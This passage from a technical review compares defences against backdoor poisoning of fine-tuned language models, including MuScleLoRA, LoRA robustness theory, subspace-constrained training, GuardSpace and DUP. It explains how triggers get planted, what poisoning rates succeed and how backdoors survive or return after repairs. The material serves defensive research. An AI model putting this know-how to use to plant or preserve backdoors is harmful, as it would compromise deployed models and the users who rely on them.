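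Rarity is also a poor sign that data is poisoned. When Zhu and colleagues mixed a small legitimate task into the training data, the same limits made the model worse at that task.

### MuScleLoRA and the frequency argument

The research group that later built the GraCeFul filter tried to fix the weakness against complex triggers. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a different account of how backdoors form. The paper treats the trained model as a function and considers how quickly its output varies as the input changes. A function has low frequency if its output varies slowly and high frequency if it varies rapidly. Judging a review is relatively high-frequency, because a small change of wording can reverse the verdict. The backdoor is low-frequency, because every input with the trigger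 gets the same label.

Neural networks tend to fit the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency ones. Wu and colleagues measured both parts while training BERT, another small language model, on poisoned SST-2. The backdoor consisted almost entirely of low frequencies, with a high-frequency share about a hundred times smaller than the clean task's, and its error reached a low level much sooner. In their account, the model learns the backdoor before the clean task, so merely slowing training would not help. The defender has to make the clean task easier to learn relative to the backdoor.

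Their method, MuScleLoRA, combines three measures. The model trains through LoRA, which limits its capacity. In one layer near the output, the method also multiplies the compressed input by a set of scaling factors:

h = W₀x + R(Lx ⊙ S)

L and R correspond to LoRA's A and B, S holds the scaling factors, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Scaling makes rapidly varying functions easier to learn. For example, to fit sin(10x), a network has to learn a curve with rapid swings, but if its input is z = 10x, it only has to learn sin(z), which swings ten times more slowly. Using several factors stretches different parts of the task by different amounts, but does little to make the low-frequency backdoor easier to learn.

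The remaining measure uses a small set of examples known to be clean, usually a few dozen. At each step, the method computes the gradient g from the untrusted data and the gradient g_c from the clean examples, and replaces g with its component along g_c:

g_a = (|g · g_c| / ‖g_c‖²) g_c

It then mixes some of the original back in:

ĝ = (1 − μ) g_a + μ g

Suppose g is (3, 4) and g_c is (1, 0). The aligned gradient g_a is then (3, 0), and with μ at 0.1 training uses (3, 0.4), which cuts the component that the clean examples don't support from 4 to 0.4. Because of the absolute value, a batch whose gradient points against the clean one, such as (−3, 4), also gives an aligned gradient of (3, 0). The share μ starts at zero and rises during training because a few dozen clean examples can't teach the whole task.

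The table compares the ASR on SST-2 for BERT and for Llama-2-7B, at 10% poison.

| Trigger | BERT, no defence | BERT, LoRA | BERT, MuScleLoRA | Llama, LoRA | Llama, MuScleLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 95% | 66% | 13% | 17% | 11% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 96% | 19% | 94% | 14% |
| Syntax | 94% | 53% | 25% | 78% | 27% |
| Writing style | 77% | 57% | 33% | 94% | 39% |

MuScleLoRA removed nearly all of the measurable backdoor in most rows, judged against how often a model with no backdoor misclassifies inputs containing the trigger. The exception was the style backdoor. Wu and colleagues suspect that it has a higher frequency than the others, so the scaling helps the model learn it too. Clean accuracy fell from about 91% to 87% on BERT and by less than two points on Llama-2-7B.

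The experiments in which Wu and colleagues removed one measure at a time show that most of the protection comes from combining LoRA with gradient alignment. With the fixed-sentence trigger on BERT, LoRA alone left an ASR of 96%, and adding the scaling factors lowered it to 75%. LoRA with gradient alignment, but without scaling, lowered it to 20%. The gap was wider on the news articles, where the ASR was 99.9% for LoRA with scaling and 4% for LoRA with alignment. Alignment without LoRA did nothing to stop the fixed-sentence backdoor on either dataset. Scaling was still useful because it recovered about four points of clean accuracy on the film reviews.

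So the strongest results depend on trusted data and on limiting both how far the weights move and in which direction. A few dozen clean examples take little work to write for a task like sorting reviews, but a defender who has them is in a better position than one who trusts nothing in the dataset. MuScleLoRA also needs scaling factors that suit the particular model, which take trial runs to find.

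### Why low rank should help, in theory

If low rank by itself made backdoors harder to plant, everyone who already uses LoRA would get some protection for free. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning by means of the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′)

F is the model's output and ∇F is its gradient with respect to the trainable weights. The kernel K measures how a small training step on input x changes the output for input x′. If K is zero, training on one input doesn't change the output for the other. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays constant during training, so we can predict how training will go from the starting weights.

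For a single layer, full fine-tuning and LoRA differ in one term. If h and h′ are two inputs to the layer, the term is h · h′ in full fine-tuning and (Ah) · (Ah′) in LoRA, where A compresses the inputs before they are compared. At rank 8, only 8 of the 4,096 directions in a layer with 4,096 inputs affect the comparison. With the usual random starting values for A, those 8 count only about a third as much as in full fine-tuning.

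For a backdoor to form, training on a triggered input should have little effect on the model's output for the same input without the trigger, so K between the two inputs should be close to zero. Liang and colleagues argue that LoRA should resist backdoors better because it has fewer directions available, so fewer triggers can meet this condition.

The same reasoning predicts that LoRA should cope worse than full fine-tuning with untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker flips labels at random to make the model worse at everything. This attack works best when the update from a wrong label also affects the model's predictions on clean examples, and passing all inputs through eight numbers makes that more likely.

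The proof makes the strong assumptions that the network is infinitely wide, the kernel never changes, and the matrix A starts with small random values. The main version also assumes that LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in only one layer, although an appendix extends the result to several. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the size of A's starting values had almost no effect on untargeted poisoning, contrary to the theory's prediction. They attribute this to the fact that real fine-tuning changes the kernel.

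A smaller kernel makes the model learn everything more slowly, including the legitimate task, so users raise the learning rate to compensate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix, and they trained low-rank LoRA at ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. The part of the theorem that depends on smaller steps may therefore not hold in practice, although the part that depends on the missing directions might.

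### What the experiments with LoRA found

The main experiments used BERT-large with a LoRA rank of 8 on six tasks, each with two possible answers. To plant the backdoor, the researchers added a short string of punctuation to between 0.1% and 0.45% of the training examples and changed their labels. They then measured accuracy on triggered test inputs, where higher accuracy means a weaker backdoor. As predicted, LoRA beat full fine-tuning by up to 30 percentage points on the film reviews and on a set of paired questions, though the two methods did about equally well on a grammar task. When the researchers instead flipped between 5% and 35% of the labels at random, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, also as predicted, and the gap grew with the share of flipped labels.

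The effect of rank also matched the theory. Between rank 4 and rank 512, higher ranks made the backdoor stronger and random label flips less harmful. However, high-rank LoRA trained at a tenth of the learning rate of low-rank LoRA, so rank was not the only difference. *Poison with Style* (2026), which describes a separate attack on models that write code, also reports higher attack success as the LoRA rank rises from 4 to 32.

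Against other attacks, LoRA's advantage varied widely. With a style trigger, accuracy on triggered inputs was 86% for LoRA and 75% for full fine-tuning. When the attacker poisoned the instruction in front of each input, the figures were 53% and 51%. Both models had learned to give the attacker's answer almost every time, and accuracy was near 50% only because that answer was right for about half the inputs.

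LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning nearly disappeared in text generation. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B on instructions, 2% of which were poisoned so that a trigger would make the model comply with harmful requests. Three attacks succeeded 87% to 93% of the time after full fine-tuning and 85% to 89% of the time after LoRA. The percentages are consistent with a test of 99 prompts, which would mean the two methods differed by six, four and two prompts on the three attacks.

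### Why ordinary LoRA still learns backdoors

These results are consistent with the many experiments in which LoRA gave little protection, because LoRA can resist backdoors better than full fine-tuning without resisting them well. Models trained with ordinary LoRA learned most of the backdoors in the MuScleLoRA tests and in the undefended runs of *GradSentry*, where the ASR was at least 50%.

Even a rank of one leaves room for a backdoor. At that rank, the correction to a layer is

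h = W₀x + b(a · x)

where a and b are single vectors. Suppose a · x is close to zero for ordinary inputs and large for inputs with the trigger, and b pushes the output towards the attacker's answer. The correction then does nothing until the trigger appears.

The amount of poison probably explains much of the disagreement. LoRA's large advantage on BERT-large came at poisoning rates below half a percent, where a backdoor is only just learnable and a slight handicap can determine whether the model learns it. At 2% the advantage was small. At 10%, the rate in the MuScleLoRA and GradSentry experiments, LoRA usually learned the backdoor, though often less completely than full fine-tuning. If so, low rank raises the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, which is useful, but the attacker may be able to supply more. The tasks and triggers also differed between these experiments, so nobody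 has yet isolated the effect of the poisoning rate.

Zhu and colleagues also found that LoRA and similar adapters defend poorly under normal settings, which was their reason for adding the global bottleneck.

### Which comes first, the task or the backdoor?

If the model learns the backdoor first, stopping training early is a poor defence, because it would leave a model with a working backdoor and a half-learned task. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) found this order in image classifiers, where the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs. The paper mentions earlier work that found networks are more accurate on clean examples early in training, but argues that this earlier finding holds only for the simplest kind of attack.

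Zhu and colleagues reply that those classifiers started from random weights. A pretrained model already has features that suit the legitimate task, so it can learn the task quickly, whereas a model trained from scratch has to build those features first and may find the trigger easier to learn. Zhu's team tested this by fine-tuning an image classifier, pretrained on a large photo collection, at a low learning rate on small pictures with a patch as the trigger. The classifier learned the legitimate task first, but when the trigger was a faint pattern blended over the whole picture, neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate stopped the backdoor.

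Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues saw the backdoor converge first in BERT, which is also pretrained. They used the same film reviews and rare words as Zhu and colleagues, but a different model and different measurements. Zhu and colleagues recorded accuracy and attack success, while Wu and colleagues recorded how far the model's scores were from the correct ones. In BERT, the error on the backdoor fluctuated at first and then dropped sharply, while the error on the clean task declined gradually. Both groups could be right, because a model may begin to learn the task first and yet finish learning the backdoor first. In that case, there would still be a period in which to stop training, but it would be short.

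A simple linear model shows why either the task or the trigger can be learned first. Suppose a feature has the value s in a share p of the training examples and zero in the rest. The first training step changes the feature's weight in proportion to p × s, and the output on those examples in proportion to p × s². If the task depends on a feature with value 1 in 90% of the examples, a trigger in the other 10% needs a value of 3 for its effect to grow as fast as the task's. If only 1% of the examples are poisoned, the trigger needs a value of about 10.

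This leaves out a lot, including the wrong labels that conflict with the task, but it agrees with most of the evidence. More poison raises p for the trigger. A paraphrase or a blended pattern changes the whole input, so it probably raises s. Pretraining strengthens the features that the task depends on, which gives the task a head start. The order in which a model learns the task and the trigger would then depend on the model, the trigger and the amount of poison, and the defender doesn't know the last two.

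### A limited update also fails to erase a backdoor

If limiting the size of an update makes it harder to add a backdoor to a model, it may also make it harder to remove one. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) fine-tuned backdoored models on clean data. Across 18 combinations of model, task and trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) after ordinary LoRA was between 84% and 100%. Full fine-tuning sometimes did much better. For RoBERTa-large on film reviews, the ASR with a rare-word trigger was 14% after full fine-tuning and 99.7% after LoRA. With a fixed-sentence trigger, it was 9% and 87%. On a grammar task, however, the backdoor survived full fine-tuning almost intact in all three models.

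The usual explanation is that a low-rank update has too little capacity to overwrite what is there. Luong and Chen put more weight on how strong the update is and where it points. They write the fine-tuned weights as W_pre + sΔW, where W_pre are the original weights, ΔW is the LoRA update and s is a factor that scales it. For a simplified linear classifier, they prove that the correct label wins on a triggered input if

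s > (ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

provided that ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr. The terms σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the original weights and of the update, and so measure their strength. ρ_bd is the strength of the existing backdoor, ρ_cl measures how well the update supports the correct label, and ρ_tr measures how much the trigger disturbs it.

As an invented example, suppose σ_pre is 20, σ_Δ is 0.5, ρ_bd is 0.4, ρ_cl is 0.5 and ρ_tr is 0.3. The threshold is then (0.4 / 0.2) × 40 = 80. If the update were less sensitive to the trigger, with ρ_tr at 0.1, the threshold would fall to 40. Both thresholds are far above the factor people normally use, which was 2 in Liang and colleagues' experiments. The formula doesn't include rank.

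Luong and Chen found that real LoRA updates are much weaker than the weights they correct. When they multiplied a trained update by larger and larger factors, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum and then fell sharply. The rank was the same throughout, so rank alone can't have kept the backdoor in place. At a factor of 128, clean accuracy also fell, which suggests that a strong update does damage if its direction is wrong.

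Luong and Chen's own method, RoRA, changes both. During training it randomly switches off some of the original weights, so the update has to learn more of the task itself, and it penalises updates that overlap with the main directions of the original weights. After training it scales the update up until it is as strong as the original weights. For a rare-word backdoor in a LLaMA model that classified film reviews, the ASR fell from 100% to 2%, with clean accuracy at 94%. For a fixed-sentence backdoor in RoBERTa-large on the grammar task, the ASR was still 75%. Luong and Chen acknowledge that their analysis is mostly linear and that they have not tested the method on very large models.

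These experiments concern forgetting, and learning a backdoor from poisoned data may work differently. But they show that two updates of the same rank can have opposite effects on a backdoor, depending on their strength and direction. Constraining only the rank leaves both unrestricted, whereas confining updates to a subspace drawn from trusted adapters restricts their direction.

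## The case for limiting which directions a model can move in

Ordinary LoRA limits how many directions an update can use in each layer, but the training data determines which ones. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that LoRA learns its subspace implicitly and gives the user no direct control over it. If the dataset is poisoned, the attacker's examples influence which directions the update uses. The defender could instead choose the directions before training, without looking at the untrusted data.

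Fine-tuning changes many numbers in a model, often several million. Each possible update is a point in a space with one dimension for each of these numbers, and a direction in that space is a particular combination of changes. Updates for legitimate tasks might occupy only a small part of the space, since many tasks require similar things from the model, such as choosing one label from a short list. If so, the defender can confine training to that part. The model then can't learn a backdoor that requires a move in some other direction, however long the training lasts and however many poisoned examples there are. Limits on epochs or capacity, by contrast, leave the backdoor possible and rely on the model not learning it within those limits.

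Limiting a model's directions only works as a defence if legitimate updates share a small set of directions and backdoors need different ones. The first premise has some independent support. In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn and colleagues trained a network that generates an adapter from a written description of a task. The network could compress hundreds of adapters and generate working ones for tasks it had not been trained on, which would be hard if adapters had nothing in common. But it can capture nonlinear relationships, so its success doesn't prove that a small set of directions is enough.

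*LoRA-Patch* (2026) includes a small comparison relevant to the second premise. It measures shifts in the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations associated with refusing a request. On Llama-3.1-8B, five backdoored adapters all shifted this direction much further than a clean adapter did. However, the comparison included only one clean adapter, and a backdoor unrelated to refusals might not cause such a shift.

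### A subspace built from existing adapters

Polly (2026), in *Learning Only What Valid Adapters Can Express*, tried the idea on flan-t5-large, an older Google model with fewer than a billion weights. The trusted pool consisted of 196 public LoRA adapters for this model. Polly confined training to the affine span of the pool, which is the set of all combinations

v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, with a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 1

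where v₁ to vₙ are the adapters, each written as one long vector. The coefficients can be negative or greater than one, so the span contains blends of the adapters and also points far beyond any of them. An affine span of 196 adapters has at most 195 dimensions. Polly trained 128 coordinates on it, whereas an ordinary adapter for a model of this size can have millions of trainable numbers.

To train inside such a subspace, one can write the update as

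v = m + Uz

Here m is the average of the pool, the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length one along the permitted directions, and z holds the coordinates. Training changes only z. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full update v, then the gradient with respect to z is Uᵀg, and a training step of size η moves the update by

Δv = −η UUᵀg

The product UUᵀg is the projection of g onto the subspace. It keeps the part of g that lies along the permitted directions and drops the rest.

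Suppose there are only two weights, and the pool contains three adapters, at (1, 2), (5, 5) and (9, 8). These lie on a straight line with direction u = (0.8, 0.6), so the defender permits only moves along that line. In one batch, the clean examples push the weights by (4, 3) and the poisoned ones push them by (−3, 4). Ordinary training would move the weights by the sum, (1, 7). The projection computes u · (1, 7) = 0.8 + 4.2 = 5 and moves the weights by 5u = (4, 3), which is the push from the clean examples alone. The poisoned examples therefore have no effect, even though the defender never identified them.

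This example favours the defence because the poison pushes at right angles to the line. If the poisoned examples pushed by (5, 0) instead, they would contribute 4u = (3.2, 2.4) to the permitted move, so most of the push would get through. The subspace's protection therefore depends on the angle between what the attacker wants and what the pool already contains.

Polly fixes the permitted directions in advance, whereas the similar-looking bottleneck from Zhu and colleagues allowed any adapter. MuScleLoRA also projects the gradient, but it needs clean examples of the new task to do so, while Polly's learner needs only adapters for other tasks.

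Polly also found that between 30% and 38% of an adapter's weight norm (its length as a vector) was redundant on the tasks tested, and that the useful remainder lay in a low-dimensional subspace that the adapters shared. This is evidence for the first premise, although a component can look redundant on ordinary inputs and still matter for unusual ones.

### What the constrained model could and could not learn

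On clean classification data, training the 128 coordinates worked as well as full LoRA fine-tuning with the same data and number of steps. The table shows the results on bad data.

| Test | Measure | LoRA | 128 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted labels, on tasks the pool covers | Exact match | 3–26% | 62–96% |
| Backdoor with a target unlike anything in the pool | ASR | 100% | 8% |
| Backdoor with a target common in the pool | ASR | – | 85% |

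Exact match is the share of answers identical to the correct one. In the first test, the attacker swaps labels, so a model that fits the data well gives wrong answers. LoRA fitted the swapped labels well, but the constrained learner didn't. This tests whether the subspace excludes a harmful objective, though it isn't a backdoor because there is no trigger.

A model that learned nothing from fine-tuning would also have passed this test. Flan-t5-large had already been trained on many classification tasks, so part of the 62% to 96% accuracy may predate the fine-tuning. Matching LoRA on clean data is therefore stronger evidence for the method on tasks where the original model does badly and the constrained model clearly improves on it.

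The constrained learner can't fit corrupted data, so its training loss on that data stays high. Polly found that the loss on garbage was about 120 times the loss on clean data, and suggests using this gap as a warning signal. For example, if the loss on clean data were 0.02 per answer, the model would be giving the answer in the data a probability of 98%. A loss 120 times as large would be 2.4, or a probability of 9%, which would be easy to notice.

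A dataset with a small share of poison would give a much weaker signal. If 2% of the examples had a loss of 2.4 and the rest had 0.02, the average would be 0.068, about 3.4 times the clean value. A somewhat harder task could produce the same average. The defender could check each example's loss separately, but the method would then be a filter and would need a threshold. Clean data can also have a high loss when the task is unlike those in the pool, so the defender couldn't use high loss to tell poison from an unfamiliar task. A backdoor that fits inside the subspace would have a low loss, so the defender would get no warning of the backdoors that the constraint fails to block.

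The most relevant tests are the backdoor tests, which used an adaptive attacker who knew the subspace and optimised the attack within it. The attack succeeded 8% of the time when its target behaviour was unlike anything in the pool, but 85% of the time when the target was something many adapters in the pool already do. Polly suggests that whether an attack succeeds depends on how close its target is to the pool's directions, but says that two tasks are too few to establish this.

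If that is right, it's a serious limitation, because attackers often want ordinary outputs. Any adapter for sorting reviews can make a model label a bad review "positive". In the "Quartz ledger" case the model has to repeat a name from the question, much as it would copy an answer out of a passage with an adapter for reading comprehension. The subspace would have to exclude these outputs' dependence on the trigger, and Polly's 85% shows that it doesn't always do so. An invitation to click on a malicious link, as in the GradSentry experiments, ought to be easier to exclude.

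It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from the choice of directions and how much from having only 128 of them. A model with so few trainable numbers might struggle to fit an exception to the task, whichever directions were chosen. A comparison with 128 randomly chosen directions would separate the two explanations.

Unconstrained fine-tuning did better on tasks that the pool covers poorly. A subspace built from old tasks can't be used to tell whether a new direction belongs to an attack or to a new skill, so the method restricts both.

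The adapters in the pool also have to be free of backdoors. If one contains a backdoor, the full affine span includes that adapter, because setting its coefficient to 1 and all others to 0 reproduces it. The defender is in effect trusting the adapters instead of the training data. A company could justify that trust if it had trained the adapters itself on data it had checked, but a defender using public adapters would have no such assurance.

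All of this evidence comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, who tested one fairly old model and published the code. Polly claims only empirical protection against the attacks tested, and notes that combinations of legitimate adapters may behave unlike any of them. In the example with two weights, the point (85, 65) lies on the permitted line but far from all three adapters, and the method does not predict how a model there would behave. So although the constraint is exact, the method cannot certify that a model is free of backdoors.

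### Protecting refusals directly

Polly's method specifies what the model may learn, whereas other researchers have specified which existing behaviour it must keep, usually its refusal of harmful requests. They are concerned with harmful fine-tuning, in which training data makes a model comply with such requests. This can happen without a trigger, and even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

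*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes GuardSpace, which uses projection in two steps. The defender first runs a set of harmful prompts through the original model and records the inputs X to each layer. Multiplying the layer's weights W by C = XXᵀ emphasises the parts of W that matter most for those prompts, and a singular value decomposition of WC sorts the parts by strength. GuardSpace freezes the strongest and builds the trainable adapter from the r weakest.

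The other step prevents the adapter from affecting the layer's output on harmful prompts. It puts a fixed projector P in front of the adapter, which contributes BAPx for an input x. P removes every direction that occurs in X, so PX = 0 and the adapter adds nothing for the recorded prompts, whatever the values of A and B. Suppose a layer has two inputs and the harmful prompts produce (3, 0) and (5, 0). P then removes the first input and keeps the second, so the adapter can use only the second to learn the new task.

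On Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned for grade-school mathematics, GuardSpace had an average harmful score of 3.6% and an accuracy of 28%, compared with 14.4% and 26% for AsFT, the best earlier method. Averaged over mathematics, film reviews and news topics, GuardSpace had a harmful score of 2.40% and an accuracy of 69.75%, compared with 8.13% and 67.87% for AsFT. Zhang and colleagues published the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, so it has passed peer review, unlike Polly's preprint.

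These results don't carry over to backdoors. If a trigger changes the layer's input for a harmful prompt from (3, 0) to (3, 2), P passes on the 2, and the adapter can learn to comply whenever that number is present. The model would still refuse the same prompt without the trigger, as the attacker intends. With real prompts, the recorded inputs might also cover the trigger's direction, but the construction doesn't ensure it.

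A method can also protect refusals by checking the model's outputs as it trains. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, start with a set of harmful prompts and safe answers, and measure how much fine-tuning has raised the loss on each answer:

Δℓᵢ = ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the model before fine-tuning and θ is the current one. Their constraint allows at most a share α of the answers to have a Δℓᵢ above a threshold τ. In the main experiments, α is 5% and τ is 0.1, a drop of about 10% in the probability of the safe answer.

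The limit applies to the share of bad cases because the average loss can barely change when a few cases get much worse. If the loss stays the same on 95 of 100 prompts and rises by 2 on the other five, the average rises by only 0.1, even though the safe answers to those five prompts have become about seven times less likely.

Training by gradients requires a quantity that changes smoothly enough to have a slope, and a count of bad cases doesn't. The method therefore replaces the count with the average of

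max(1 + β(Δℓᵢ − τ), 0)

which is at least 1 for every answer above the threshold, so keeping the average below α also keeps the share of bad cases below α. With β at 10 and τ at 0.1, as in the main experiments, the expression reduces to 10Δℓᵢ, or zero if the loss has fallen. The constraint then amounts to an average increase of at most 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. That is still an average, but a strict one in which gains on some prompts can't offset losses on others.

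At each step, the method compares the planned move with the constraint. If L is the fine-tuning loss and g(θ) is now the amount by which the average exceeds α, the move becomes

d = −∇L − λ∇g

where λ is zero if the planned move is acceptable and otherwise just large enough to make it so. For instance, if the planned move is (3, 4), the constraint gets worse fastest in the direction (0, 1), and the model is already at the limit, then λ is 4 and the move becomes (3, 0). The forbidden direction can change at every step, while all other directions stay open. The constraint would hold throughout an idealised continuous version of training, but real training estimates the gradients from small batches and can overstep it.

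Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned three models with 4 to 9 billion weights on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful, and report that their method consistently outperformed seven other defences. That poisoning rate makes the test severe, although the defender also had 5,000 safe examples. But the constraint has the same gap as GuardSpace against backdoors. A backdoored model satisfies the constraint because it answers the safety prompts properly when they lack the trigger. The "Quartz ledger" backdoor doesn't involve harmful requests, so neither method would protect against it.

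### Do harmful updates have directions of their own?

Some researchers doubt that directions can separate good behaviour from bad. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested whether they can, using five open models. They took the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training and used its strongest directions as a candidate "safety subspace". If those directions are the columns of a matrix U, then P = UUᵀ keeps the part of a later update that lies in the subspace, and I − P keeps the rest.

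Harmful and useful fine-tuning interacted with the subspace in similar ways, which suggests that it isn't specific to safety. The subspace contained about the same share of both kinds of update. Keeping only the part of an update inside the subspace made mathematics training more effective, and harmful training more harmful, than keeping an equally large part in random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions in which any change, good or bad, has a large effect on the model.

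They then mixed harmful examples into mathematics data and projected the finished update. For a Qwen model with about 1.5 billion weights, training on this mixture raised accuracy from 47% to 60% and harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. One projection reduced harmfulness to 1.65 but also lowered accuracy to 53%. A projection with randomly picked directions did about as well, at 1.62 and 52%. Both projections removed most of the added harmfulness and roughly half of the gain in accuracy, so shrinking the update seems to have mattered more than which directions the projection used.

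The conclusion doesn't directly contradict Polly's method, which doesn't involve finding a safety subspace. The method builds its subspace from useful tasks and works only if poison falls outside it. A separate measurement by Ponkshe and colleagues is more worrying for this approach. They compared the main directions of useful, harmful and safety updates, and found that all pairs overlapped more than chance would predict. In models that had gone through standard alignment training, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. If useful and harmful tasks share directions, a subspace built from useful adapters could still allow plenty of harmful changes.

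A tighter constraint leaves an update less room. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the smallest subspace in the projection experiments, with 1% of the possible directions, leaves 40 × 4,096 = 163,840 numbers free to vary, while Polly's method leaves 128 for the entire model. Two updates can share their main directions in every matrix but combine them quite differently, so this overlap doesn't mean that a harmful update would fit into Polly's subspace.

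The objection therefore weakens Polly's argument but doesn't refute it. It makes useful tasks and harmful behaviour seem less likely to occupy separate regions, and the 85% success rate of one of the backdoors is consistent with that doubt. But the experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues, whose paper also appeared at ICLR 2026, didn't test triggers or a subspace built from a pool of task adapters. They covered only linear subspaces, which doesn't weaken the objection because Polly's subspace is also linear.

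The objection applies more strongly to methods that try to isolate safety. GuardSpace is partly an exception, because it derives its directions from the model's responses to harmful prompts rather than from the difference between two sets of weights. However, Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and useful prompts produce overlapping activations, so removing every direction that harmful prompts use should also remove some that useful tasks need. GuardSpace was still more accurate than AsFT on average, so the overlap evidently leaves enough directions for tasks like those tested.

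### Projecting during training or afterwards

Ponkshe and colleagues projected updates after training had finished, whereas Polly's learner stays in the subspace throughout. The timing can make a large difference to what the model learns. Suppose a task needs two weights to add to 2, with loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², and training starts at (0, 0). Unrestricted training moves both weights equally and ends at (1, 1), where the loss is zero. If the defender then removes the second direction, the result is (1, 0) and the loss is 1. If the defender instead allows only the first direction from the start, training ends at (2, 0), where the loss is zero.

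Constrained training can thus make up for the missing direction, which is a reason to expect less damage to accuracy than the projection experiments showed. But the model can also still learn the backdoor from poisoned data if the permitted directions are enough to produce it, whereas a projection after training might have destroyed the backdoor by removing part of it.

Projection after training has another weakness, which Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied in backdoored adapters. Their setting is that of a recipient who has a finished adapter and the clean original model, but no training data. The recipient runs 12 ordinary instructions through the adapter with and without an extra phrase, finds the direction u in which the adapter's output changes most, and removes it from the matrix B:

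B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

In the paper's standard test, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 60.4% to 0% in under five seconds, so by that measure the backdoor was gone. It worked even when the extra phrase was "thank you" and the recipient knew nothing about the real trigger.

The backdoor returned after brief retraining on only five poisoned examples. After one pass over them, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 92% and 100% for most of the repair methods that Fu and Gao tested, including *LoRA-Patch*. A clean model that had never been backdoored was still at 0% after one pass but reached 100% after two, so only the results from the first pass show that part of the old backdoor had survived.

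LoRA's structure explains why part of the backdoor survives the projection. In a rank-one backdoor b(a · x), the projection removes the push towards the attacker's answer from b but leaves a unchanged. The adapter still responds strongly to the trigger, so retraining only has to reconnect that response to the output. With Fu and Gao's own repair, which edits both matrices, the ASR in their larger test was 0% after the first pass and about 43% after the second.

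A model confined to a trusted subspace from the start should have less of this residue, because it can't learn the parts of a backdoor that need other directions. But the protection lasts only as long as the constraint. If the company later runs ordinary LoRA on another untrusted dataset, the model can again move in any direction.

Fu and Gao also ran an experiment that separates the direction of an update from its size. They retrained a harmless adapter on the five poisoned examples, and after two passes the ASR was 42%, compared with 100% for the original model, so training on harmless data had made the backdoor harder to learn. They then rotated the harmless adapter's output matrix at random, which changed the update's direction but preserved its size, rank and singular values, and the ASR went back up to 100%. The loss of resistance must therefore come from the change of direction. The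 exact 42% figure means little, since it is consistent with five successes on 12 prompts.

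## Defences that combine the two or neutralise poison without finding it

Filters miss some poisoned examples, and limits on updates fail to prevent some backdoors, so a defender can use both and hope that each makes up for the other's failures. Alternatively, the defender can change what the poisoned examples teach the model, without having to find them all.

### Stacking a filter and a limit

Suppose a dataset of 5,000 examples contains 250 poisoned ones. A filter with 95% recall removes about 238 of them and leaves about 12. If it deletes few clean examples, the poisoning rate falls from 5% to about 0.25%.

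It is then easier for a limit on updates to prevent a backdoor, because only 12 poisoned examples remain instead of 250. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, LoRA's largest advantage over full fine-tuning came at poisoning rates below 0.5%. But if the remaining 12 examples are still enough to plant the backdoor, the ASR can be as high as if the filter had removed nothing, and the backdoor would not show up in the average training loss. Whether 12 are enough depends on the absolute number of examples an attacker needs.

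The 12 are also not a random sample, because they are the ones the filter was least able to distinguish from clean data. If the attacker used several triggers, all 12 may contain the same one.

It is tempting to multiply the two failure rates. If the filter misses 5% and the limit fails 10% of the time, the combination would seem to fail 0.5% of the time. However, the 5% is a share of examples, while the 10% is a share of attacks. The defender needs to know how often an attack gets enough poison past the filter to plant a backdoor, and then

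P(both fail) = P(filter fails) × P(limit fails, given that the filter failed)

A defender can multiply the failure rates of the filter and the limit only if the two fail independently. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 attacks beat the filter, and 100 out of the same 1,000 beat the limit. If the failures are independent, the limit also fails on 10% of the attacks that beat the filter, so 10 attacks succeed. If the same 100 attacks beat both defences, all 100 succeed, as many as with the filter alone.

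A filter and a limit on learning might tend to miss the same attacks or different ones. Poisoned examples that closely resemble the legitimate task are hard for a filter to detect and for a limit to block, so both defences would tend to fail on them. But a conspicuous trigger is easy to learn early in training and also easy to detect. Fixed sentences often survived the tight limits that Zhu and colleagues tried, while *GradSentry* reports catching every example with a fixed-sentence trigger. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to run both defences on the same attacks and count how many attacks beat both.

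### DUP: flag suspects, then unlearn

A defence can also use detection to guide a restricted update, rather than running the two steps independently. In *DUP* (AAAI 2026), Hu, Ding and colleagues flag suspicious inputs and then train a LoRA correction that breaks the link between trigger and target. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* had earlier combined isolation and unlearning for images.

DUP is designed for a recipient who has a backdoored model and a few clean examples, but no training data. It flags triggered inputs as they arrive and uses them for the repair, so someone has to use the trigger before the repair can start. A company that did its own fine-tuning could presumably search its training data instead, though the experiments don't cover this. The method has five steps:

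1. Use the clean examples to choose the three layers in which the classes are furthest apart. For each layer, record the average hidden state c and the covariance Σ, which describes the normal spread around it.
2. For a new input with hidden state f, compute the Mahalanobis distance √((f − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − c)). This is the distance from the average, measured relative to the normal spread in each direction.
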